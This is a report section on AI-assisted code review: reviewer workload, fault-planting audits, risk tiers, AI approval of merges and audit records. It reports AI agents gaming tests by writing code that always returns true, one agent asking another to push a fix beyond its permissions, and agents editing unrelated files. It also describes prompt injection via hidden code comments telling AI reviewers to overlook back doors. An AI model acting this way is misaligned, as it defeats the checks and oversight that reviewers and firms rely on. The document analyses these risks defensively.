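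In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers working without one, but not a greater number of serious problems, and they saved no time. Saarland University (2025) also reports that, when writing code, programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely than those paired with another person to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically.

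In the largest experiment on this question, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The code was either simple or complex, the revision was either correct or wrong, and a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either on its own or in combination with complexity.

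So a firm can't count on an "AI-written" label to make reviewers careful, although other experiments did find that labels had effects. Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) describes a study of 28 developers who checked and repaired code from Copilot. Those who knew where the code came from performed better, but they also had a higher workload and relied more on Copilot. Labels are easy to add and useful for record-keeping, but simpler changes seem more likely to help reviewers notice faults.

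### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted these pull requests less than human-written ones.

They also said they wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behavior (41.0%). For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests, and the most common reason was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through the critical cases (55.2%). If they ran out of time and were still unsure about part of a change, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

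Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report further answers, apparently from the same survey. Respondents imagined revisions that had passed CI and rated how likely they were to accept each one without asking for more explanation:

| Type of revision | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
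| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behavior unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The biggest drop was for refactoring, where a pass is good evidence only if the existing tests cover everything the code does. Few respondents would accept a revision to security-sensitive code because it passed CI, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The differences between the columns probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

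These answers seem to contradict the rising approvals in the AIDev records. Both could be accurate, since the records cover 2025 and the survey is more recent. People also describe stricter standards than they apply, especially at the end of a day when many changes are still waiting for review. A firm that bases its acceptance standard on what reviewers say they do should compare it with their actual reviews.

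The best evidence on how reviewers experience the load comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), by Newman, Bird and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Also, 56% agreed that review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

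Fatigue seems to affect the reviews. 35% of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time, and 47% said changes were too large at least half the time. 49% said authors were now less able to explain their changes, while 26% said they were more able. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

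Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as design and intent. This division of labor is reasonable if tests and AI reviewers catch the details, but 40% also reported more code that was subtly incorrect than before, while 26% reported less. However, far more respondents said that descriptions lacking context had become rarer than said they had become more common.

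Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who hadn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to try it. Yet 78% of them thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Newman and colleagues didn't measure either effect. Only 9% of the people they invited gave usable answers, and all worked at one company, so the percentages are a rough guide to what other firms would find.

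### How many minutes each change gets

The median respondent in that survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Suppose the online shop has eight reviewers who each spend six hours, or 48 hours in total. The time available for each change is simply those hours divided by the number of changes:

| Changes per week | Minutes per change | Reviewer-hours needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 30 | 48 |
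| 160 | 18 | 80 |
| 240 | 12 | 120 |

A reviewer who has 12 minutes instead of 30 for a 200-line change has to read about 17 lines a minute instead of 7. In the same time, the reviewer also has to read the description, the tests and any code outside the diff, write comments, and look again after the author responds. To keep the original 30 minutes, the shop would need twelve more reviewers, or 15 hours of review a week from each of its existing eight.

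If the reviewers spend 30 minutes on each review and nothing else changes, they finish 96 changes a week while 240 arrive. After four weeks, 576 are waiting, which is six weeks of work. Few managers would tolerate that backlog, so reviewers will probably speed up without anyone deciding that they should.

Delays start well before reviewers run out of hours. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and changes that arrive at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With 30-minute reviews, the average wait is half an hour when the reviewer is 50% busy, two hours at 80% and nine and a half hours at 95%. A team of reviewers sharing one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply near full capacity. A plan that books all 48 hours therefore leaves no spare time for a busy week.

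The shop also doesn't have to divide its review time evenly. It could use the same 48 hours to spend 30 minutes on each of its 60 riskiest changes and 6 minutes on each of the other 180. That would be an improvement only if somebody can identify the risky changes and a six-minute review is worth doing at all.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Short of ending human review for some changes, a firm can make each review easier, slow the arrival of new changes, or add time. Newman and colleagues asked which practices people had used or seen, and which two had helped most:

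| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Changes must be ready, with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| The platform blocks changes above a set size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |

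These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviewers caught more faults. A rarely used practice also can't score highly in the last column. Size limits look better if we count only the people who had seen them, about three in five of whom put them in their top two.

**Smaller changes** have the most research behind them, but the results are mixed. Singh and colleagues' result on complexity supports them, and Farrag cites earlier work at Microsoft in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. However, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, found that when a change was split into coherent parts, reviewers raised fewer false alarms but found no more real defects. Splitting also adds changes to the queue. It probably helps most when it separates different kinds of work. If an agent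 fixes the shipping charge and renames forty variables in one pull request, the reviewer has to look for the fix among the renames.

**Author pre-review** means that the person who ran the agent reads the change before asking a colleague to review it. The author should be able to say what the change is for, what they checked and what they are unsure about. This returns some of the work to the person who saved time by using the agent, and it addresses the complaint that authors can't explain their changes. Pre-review loses its value if the author only runs an AI reviewer and forwards the result. A reviewer can test whether the author understands the change by asking one question about the code, and can send the change back if the author has to ask the agent for the answer.

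**Limits on open changes** stop authors from adding to the queue faster than reviewers can empty it. Some respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey proposed them, but the survey offers no evidence of their effect. There is still reason to expect shorter waits, because over the long run the average time in the queue equals the number of open changes divided by the number finished per week. If sixteen engineers may each have three changes open, the queue holds at most 48, and a team that finishes 96 a week will keep the average time to half a week or less. An engineer who reaches the limit has a reason to review someone else's work instead of starting another agent. The limit should count everything an engineer's agents submit, and it needs an exception for urgent fixes.

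**Protected review time** ensures that reviewers have the hours the calculation assumes. Newman and colleagues found that allocating more time was among the most highly rated ways for individuals to cope, and they recommend that firms count review work in performance evaluations. Otherwise, reviewing carefully puts engineers at a disadvantage if they are judged by how many changes they merge. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, though they tested neither. Rotation can assign changes to people who don't know the code, and older research that Farrag cites linked reviewers' lack of expertise in a module to more defects after release. Rotating among people who know the code is safer.

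**Planting faults** in changes sent for review directly measures how often reviewers catch them, which the other remedies are supposed to improve. Mutation testing checks test suites in the same way, and airport security tests screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The case for using the method in code review rests mainly on reasoning, so a firm should start with a trial.

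The firm submits a few changes with known faults among the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. The faults have to pass the tests, or CI will catch them first. Good sources include surviving mutants, past defects that escaped into production, and misreadings of requirements such as the 30-day rule. Reviewers should know in advance that the program exists, and the platform must block a planted change from merging even if somebody approves it.

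Planting five faults a week would take one of the shop's 48 review hours, at 12 minutes each, and give 65 results in a quarter. If reviewers caught 39, their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 71%. Suppose they also found 30 real faults that quarter. If real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 in all and the reviewers missed about 20. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number missed could be between 12 and 33. Reliably detecting a fall in the rate from 80% to 60% between two quarters would take about 80 planted faults in each, which is more than the 65 planted here.

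The firm should report the results by team, because five faults spread over eight people are too few to judge any one person. The results would also help answer the question the AIDev records leave open. If comments become rarer while the detection rate holds steady, the reviewers have probably adjusted sensibly to better code. If the detection rate falls too, they have stopped looking closely, and the firm can try smaller changes or longer reviews and see whether the rate recovers.

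## Deciding which changes may merge without a human reader

The online shop's reviewers have time to spend half an hour on only 96 of its 240 weekly changes. They could keep up if the other 144 merged without a human reader. Some firms now let an AI reviewer replace the human one on routine changes. An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads a proposed change and comments on it or approves it. Prominent security guidance advises against this replacement. One company has nevertheless banned human review of its code.

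### The dispute over human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what has changed. An agent can compare a change with the whole codebase and its history, and it doesn't get tired. He calls the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people review it, a dead end. The code looks plausible, the tests pass and careful reading takes too long, so people approve changes without checking them, and the queue grows as agents write faster.

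Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Despite his paper's title, he proposes to end human review only for routine changes, though he thinks those are the vast majority.

His doubts about human review have some support. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that people had approved over half of the changes to one of its largest repositories without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A quick, silent approval can be enough for a one-word fix, but it's hard to believe that it was enough for all of these changes.

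The evidence that agents would do better is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on scores from SWE-bench. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, and fixing a bug is a different skill from finding one in somebody else's code. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and Dautovi and Wu's AI-based checker changed about a quarter of its verdicts when they reran it. Even an excellent explanation from an agent doesn't spread knowledge if nobody reads it. Monperrus accepts that informal conversation would suffer and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

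StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's technology chief, says that people on its AI team must not write or review code. The team first tried relying on tests, but its agent took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates what share of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real ones.

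These are large-scale held-out tests, and they address the problem of agents editing their own checks. They don't cover requirements that nobody wrote a scenario for. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it.

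OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, is also mainly concerned with responsibility. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells firms to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to require a developer's approval before merging it. The approval is supposed to mean that the developer has read and understood the change, and an AI reviewer's approval is no substitute. OWASP also warns that agents often edit files unrelated to the task, and that people who concentrate on the requested change miss these edits. It calls this the most common failure of review with coding agents. This failure is a good reason to improve review, but because human reviewers are the ones missing the edits, it isn't evidence that human approval makes a change safe.

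The volunteers who build the Debian operating system voted on eight proposals about AI in August 2026. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, but Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test what the tools produce. A proposed ban failed, with 257 voters preferring "none of the above" and 144 preferring the ban. Debian's rule requires a human reader, but that reader can be the contributor who used the tool, so the rule would allow a developer to merge an agent's change that no colleague had seen.

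*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle position in which AI does much of the reviewing and people keep the decisions, partly so that the team still understands its own code. This proposal, too, is not backed by an experiment.

Monperrus and OWASP both want a person to approve high-risk changes but disagree about routine ones. For routine changes, a firm needs to know how many faults a human reader would catch that the tests and the AI reviewer miss, and how much harm those faults would do. It can assign accountability separately by naming an engineer responsible for each change, though OWASP would say that nobody can be accountable for code they haven't read.

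### How AI review works at Anthropic and on GitHub

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of AI review, but it sells the tool it describes, and outsiders haven't checked its figures. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), opening a pull request starts several agents that look for bugs in parallel. They then check their findings, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. Clinton adds that each agent has a narrow focus, can look up past incidents and must write a proof that its finding is valid. A review typically costs $15 to $25, so the shop would pay $3,600 to $6,000 a week for its 240 changes.

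In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its login system. The AI reviewer marked it as critical, and the engineer admitted they wouldn't have noticed the problem. The tool finds something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines.

The share of Anthropic's changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show that reviews catch more faults. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, though they may ignore some bad findings without marking them.

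Clinton gives a more useful figure, reporting that Anthropic judges its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would be a real improvement. But Anthropic made this judgment with hindsight, and it implies that about two thirds of the bugs would get through again.

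Anthropic has gradually let the AI reviewer decide more. In March 2026, the tool couldn't approve changes. By July, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the AI reviewer alone was checking many changes to the product's outer layers, while a named code owner still read every change to its core. It took the team more than six months to get there. People reviewed everything at first, and the team handed over each group of files once it was satisfied that the AI reviewer caught all the issues there. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a test set and reruns the set whenever it changes the reviewer or the underlying model.

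Clinton describes similar safeguards across Anthropic. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which it only posts comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. The company sorts its code by risk, and some codebases still require human approval for every change. The company logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people later review a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

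Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. In its playbook, it says that the AI reviewer's findings should neither approve nor block a change on their own, that a code owner must approve the change, and that the agent that wrote it must have no way to approve it. Even that last rule can be hard to enforce. After a model upgrade, one of Anthropic's agents, which could diagnose incidents but not change code, asked another agent to push a fix. A human review stopped it. A firm therefore has to consider what its agents can ask each other to do, as well as what each can do alone.

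GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on September 1 that approvals from its AI reviewer can count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the AI's approval, as it would a person's. In a repository that requires one approval, turning the feature on allows a change to merge without any human approval, so anyone relying on that requirement now has to check whether AI approvals count.

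### What happened at firms that removed the human reader

Three firms have published results for changes that merged on an AI system's approval. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes separate agents that check, among other things, the problem description, safety, logic and whether the change matches its stated purpose. The agents approve the 19% of Intercom's changes that merge without a human reader. They refuse large changes, which encourages engineers to submit smaller ones. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that merge time at Customer.io, a maker of messaging software, fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. At Vercel, an AI model labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes are approved automatically.

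All three reported no bad outcomes at first. The last column applies the rule of three to show how high the true rate could still be:

| Firm | Changes approved by AI | Bad outcomes | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (pilot) | Over 100 | 0 reverts | 3% |
| Bates (Customer.io) | 500 | 0 production incidents | 0.6% |
| Vercel | 671 | 0 reverts | 0.4% |

Counting reverts, which undo merged changes, misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole, and faults that an engineer fixed with a later change. The changes approved to merge without a human reader were also supposed to be the safe ones, so the organization should compare them with similar changes that a person reviewed.

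Vercel made that comparison. Of 513 low-risk changes that people chose to have reviewed, two were later reverted, while none of the unreviewed changes were. If review made no difference, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't favor either method. Engineers may also have asked for review when they were less sure of their work. Skipping review on these changes did no obvious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in faults.

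Two of Intercom's other arguments are weaker than they look. It reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. This compares changes by who wrote them, not who approved them, and people may give agents the easier tasks. Intercom also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past, but they had presumably approved nearly all the harmless changes too.

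The best argument for automatic approval may be that it improves human review of the remaining changes. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. In Newman and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. Human review still failed at least once in Vercel's trial, when a person approved a change to the site's redirects that the model had labeled high risk, and the change caused an incident.

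### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A firm that doubts its AI reviewer can add a second one. Monperrus recommends using several independent agents and merging a change only if they all agree. A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the 20 that got past the first, so 4 get past both. If the second reviewer finds the same faults hard, it might miss 60% of those 20:

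| How the misses are related | Second reviewer misses, of the first's 20 | Faults that get past both, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4 |
| Partly shared | 60% | 12 |
| Identical | 100% | 20 |

Each reviewer performs equally well in every row, so the firm can't find out which row it is in by testing them separately. If the misses are partly shared and the firm assumes they are independent, it will expect only a third as many faults to get through as actually do.

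Both reviewers seem likely to miss the same problems when they run on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family share training data and therefore blind spots. If the reviewer also has no outside specification, it can only check the code against itself. Clinton claims that Anthropic's narrowly focused reviewers don't share blind spots, but offers no measurements. Narrow instructions probably help, since an agent told to look only for leaked passwords is less likely to be distracted, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

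In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions hides any one version's mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch program from the same specification without talking to each other. They ran a million test cases on every version and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

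In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, asking agents for 69 versions in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more versions failed together 429 times, when only 115 such failures were expected. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

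*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. That share fell below 30% when all the solutions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

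These experiments tested agents writing code, and the results may differ for agents reviewing it. As a rough illustration, if a second reviewer achieved the same shares of the possible gain, both reviewers would miss about 13 faults per 100, or more than 15 if they ran on the same model. The table's middle row is therefore a more sensible starting assumption than its first.

A firm can measure how often both reviewers miss the same fault by planting 100 known faults in test changes and giving all the changes to each reviewer. AI reviewers don't need to be unaware of the test, so the firm can run it in one afternoon, outside the normal queue. At Anthropic's prices, it would cost $1,500 to $2,500 per reviewer. If both miss the same 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the shared miss rate is about 7% to 20%, which rules out the 4% expected if the reviewers' misses were independent.

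To reduce the overlap, a firm can choose reviewers from different developers and give at least one of them information that the writer didn't have. For the shop's returns policy, that might be customer service's examples of valid and invalid returns. Requiring every reviewer to approve can send more good changes to a person unnecessarily. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good changes, two together will send between 5% and 10% of them to a person.

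An attacker can make the AI reviewers fail together. A comment hidden in the code can instruct one to overlook a back door, and the same text will probably work on other copies of the model. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have. Vercel removes invisible characters before its model reads a change, never automatically approves work from first-time contributors, and lets the model choose only between two labels. Vercel says the worst an attack could achieve is the approval of one low-risk change, but that seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled as low risk. Rules that don't depend on a model, such as requiring a named owner to approve changes to the login code, are a safer defense.

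### Assigning risk tiers

A risk tier groups changes by the harm a fault could do, and each tier has its own standard for acceptance. Five factors are enough to assign most changes to a tier. Reversibility, reach and data sensitivity determine how severe the harm could be, while the strength of the tests and the novelty of the change affect how likely a fault is to get through.

| Factor | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
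|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Undoing the merge repairs everything | Someone must also correct the effects, for example by writing to customers | Some effects are permanent |
| Reach | Nothing else depends on the changed lines | A few features depend on them | Most of the product depends on them |
| Data sensitivity | No personal data or money | Names, addresses or order histories | Passwords, card details, or how much people pay |
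| Strength of the tests | Checks that the agent didn't write would expose a likely fault | They would expose some faults | No independent check covers the change |
| Novelty | The team has merged many similar changes | Familiar code with new behavior | A new design or outside component |

The worst rating among the first three factors sets the starting tier. If the tests and novelty are both rated low risk, a medium change drops to the low tier. If either is rated high risk, a low or medium change moves up one tier. A change in the high tier stays there. These rules are more complicated than adding up points, but they prevent four good ratings from outweighing the risk of permanently deleting customer records.

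Low-tier changes merge after automated checks and an AI review, and people read a sample of them later. Medium-tier changes need one human reader other than the author. High-tier changes need approval from the person responsible for that part of the product, along with evidence specific to the change. The cutoffs are a matter of judgment, but a firm can check them by rating the changes behind its last twenty incidents. If several of those changes rate as low-tier, the cutoffs are too loose.

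Here is how four of the shop's changes would come out:

| Change | Harm if wrong | Tests and novelty | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the "Buy" button "Place order" | Low | Good check, familiar | Low |
| Refactor the code that estimates delivery dates | Medium | Strong tests, familiar | Low |
| Start the 10% discount at $80 instead of $100 | High | Strong tests, familiar | High |
| Merge two address columns in the customer database and delete the originals | High | Some tests, new structure | High |

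For the button, the shop needs an automated check that only display text has changed and a screenshot showing that the new label fits. An AI review is still worthwhile, because even a harmless-looking text change can conflict with the code. Intercom's AI reviewer once objected to a one-line change because the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. Text that states a price, a returns period or a legal term is a promise to customers, so the shop should treat a change to that text like a change to the rule itself.

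The refactor shouldn't alter any delivery date. The evidence is that the existing tests pass without edits, that they catch faults planted in the rewritten lines, and that the old and new versions give the same dates for 100,000 past orders. Vercel classes refactoring in general as low risk, while the developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey were far less willing to accept it from an AI than from a person. Which position is reasonable depends on whether this evidence exists. Without any independent tests, the refactor would move up to the high tier, and it is usually less work to write the tests first, as a separate change.

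The code for the discount is trivial, but the requirement could be misunderstood. The pricing manager should supply expected totals for orders of $79.99, $80 and $100 before seeing the agent's work. The shop should then run past orders through both versions and list every total that differs. Only orders from $80 up to just under $100 should appear. The person responsible for pricing reads the change and that list, because an AI reviewer can't know whether the manager meant "$80 or more" or "over $80".

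The shop needs to rehearse the database migration on a recent copy of the real data, counting customers and addresses before and after, and to test its backup by restoring it. The person responsible for the database should read both the script and the results. The shop can also make the change less dangerous by splitting it up. It can add the new column, copy the addresses and switch the software over, then wait a few weeks before deleting the old columns, which is the only permanent step.

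An agent shouldn't choose the tier of a change it wrote. Fixed rules can send anything that touches payments, logins, migrations, CI files or the agents' own instructions to the high tier. An AI model can then read the remaining changes and raise their tier, but never lower it. The fixed rules matter because models also misjudge risk. Vercel's model labeled 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, and therefore 7% as low. Some of those may have been harmless. But if the shop relied on such a model alone and made ten changes a week that affected data integrity, about three a month would merge without a human reader.

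Agents can also split a risky change into several that each look harmless, especially if the process rewards small changes. The shop can prevent this by giving all changes made for one request the same tier as the riskiest one.

### Trying out automated approval and sampling the results

A trial should begin with the AI reviewer only commenting or labeling. Vercel first had its model label changes without affecting anything, and spent about three weeks improving the prompt. It then showed engineers the labels and the reasons for them, with a link for reporting mistakes. Low-risk changes started to merge automatically only after that.

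Vercel also decided in advance when it would stop, for example if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%. This was wise, because a team that has got used to faster merging will find reasons to continue. But the limit was too loose to protect low-risk changes. Only about 0.4% of the reviewed low-risk changes were reverted, so the revert rate for low-risk changes could have risen more than tenfold without reaching 5.1%. A firm should set a separate limit for each tier.

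During the trial, the firm can send a random tenth of the eligible changes to a human reader before they merge. If the readers find nothing that the AI reviewer missed, the firm has direct evidence that such changes don't need a human reader. Vercel's comparison couldn't provide this evidence because its engineers chose which changes to have reviewed.

After the trial, reviewers keep checking a sample of the automatically merged changes. Suppose the shop automatically merges 100 changes to text or documentation and 44 refactors and similar changes each week. Reviewers read 10 of the first kind and 11 of the second, chosen at random. At 12 minutes each, this takes about four hours a week and leaves 27 minutes instead of 30 for each of the 96 changes that people review before merging.

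Because the sample favors riskier changes, the shop has to weight the results. For example, readers might find one unacceptable text change and four unacceptable refactors in a 13-week quarter. They read one in ten text changes and one in four refactors, so the estimated totals are 10 and 16. That makes 26 bad changes among 1,872, or 1.4%. Without weighting, the rate would be five bad changes among the 273 that people read, or 1.8%. The estimate is rough with so few cases, but the shop can still use it to see that refactors deserve attention first.

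The readers should record their own verdict before they see the AI reviewer's, or they will tend to agree with it. When they find a serious fault, that kind of change should go back to human review until the team knows why the AI reviewer missed it. Sampling happens after a change is merged and perhaps released to customers, so it can't prevent the first harm and suits only changes the firm can undo.

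A new model can invalidate the results of a trial. At Ona, which makes development environments for coding agents, Stark reports that swapping the model behind the AI reviewer counts as a material change to company policy. Changing the reviewer's prompt or the criteria for low-risk changes needs approval from the head of product design and engineering. Such control is warranted even for a one-line setting, because it determines which changes nobody reads. Before switching models, a firm should test the new one on the firm's planted faults and past incidents, and let it comment but not approve changes for a few weeks.

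## Recording who approved a change and on what evidence

The online shop now requires a person to approve its medium- and high-tier changes. Months later, an auditor may ask who approved the new discount and what that person checked. The shop will answer using the hosting platform's records. These show which account approved the change, but not whether a person or an agent made the decision.

### What an approval record holds

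When somebody approves a pull request, GitHub saves a review. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists what it contains. Four fields matter most to an auditor:

| Field | What it holds | For the shop's discount change |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The login that submitted the review | `pricing-lead` |
| Revision | The identifier of the exact version reviewed | `a41f9c2` |
| State | Approval, request for changes, or comment only | Approved |
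| Time | When the account submitted the review | October 6, 14:32 |

Recording the revision identifier matters because authors often push more edits after a review. Any edit produces a new identifier, so an auditor can tell whether the merged version is the approved one.

No field in GitHub's review record shows who decided to approve a change. If an agent can use the pricing lead's login, it can submit an approval, and GitHub will store the same four values as if the lead had submitted it. Teams could always script approvals, but a coding agent can also read the change and write a convincing comment to go with its approval.

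Public records don't always show who approved a change. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 completed pull requests from AIDev, mostly from the spring and summer of 2025, and recorded who started and who merged each one. Automated accounts carried out only 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the automation was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs look the same whether a person turned on automatic merging in advance or an agent acted alone.

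Chung and Hassan therefore treat those 21 merges, 0.07% of the total, as an upper limit on how often an agent had real authority to merge. But the limit holds only if agents use accounts that identify them as agents. They classified accounts by GitHub's label and by name, so they would have counted an agent that merged through a person's account as a person.

### Separation of duties and SOC 2

Separation of duties is the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. It guards against mistakes and fraud. Under this rule, an engineer who wants to send customers' refunds to a private bank account has to persuade or deceive a colleague. Requiring two user accounts gives this protection only if two people control them.

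Auditors check this rule, among many others, in a SOC 2 audit, a common audit of service firms' controls. The resulting report helps a firm's customers judge whether its controls address the risks to what it has promised them, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, sets the criteria. Under criterion CC8.1, which covers changes, a firm "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures, as quoted in *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019).

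CC8.1 doesn't specify how a firm should do this. Each firm has to identify its own controls that meet the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The AICPA adds "points of focus" as guidance, such as testing changes before deployment, approving them before implementation and having a process for emergencies, but a firm doesn't have to meet every one. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, calls it critical to separate duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Taken literally, that would rule out accepting an agent's change on the basis of the agent's own tests.

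CC8.1 doesn't strictly require a second person's approval, but a firm that tells its auditor that a second person approves every change has to be able to show that this happens.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a firm that had made this choice. Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyzes borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to use a second person's approval as its evidence for CC8.1. Manji is its technical lead and one of its three engineers.

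Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel. Most wrote changes, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and one ran the merges. They all used Manji's GitHub account, which had administrator rights. The other two engineers' agents used those engineers' accounts, and no agent had an account of its own.

The team merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. The firm's rule was that a change could enter the main branch, the shared copy of the code, only after an account other than the author's had approved it and a required check had passed. The firm introduced the rule in stages. These figures leave out 63 routine updates by a bot:

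| Period | Merges | Approved first, on the merged revision | Passed the check first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, into the main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During setup, code in practice only had to pass the tests to be accepted. About 97% of merges had passed the check, but only 27% had a valid approval. From October 3, every merge into the main branch had both, and an auditor looking only at GitHub would have found no exceptions.

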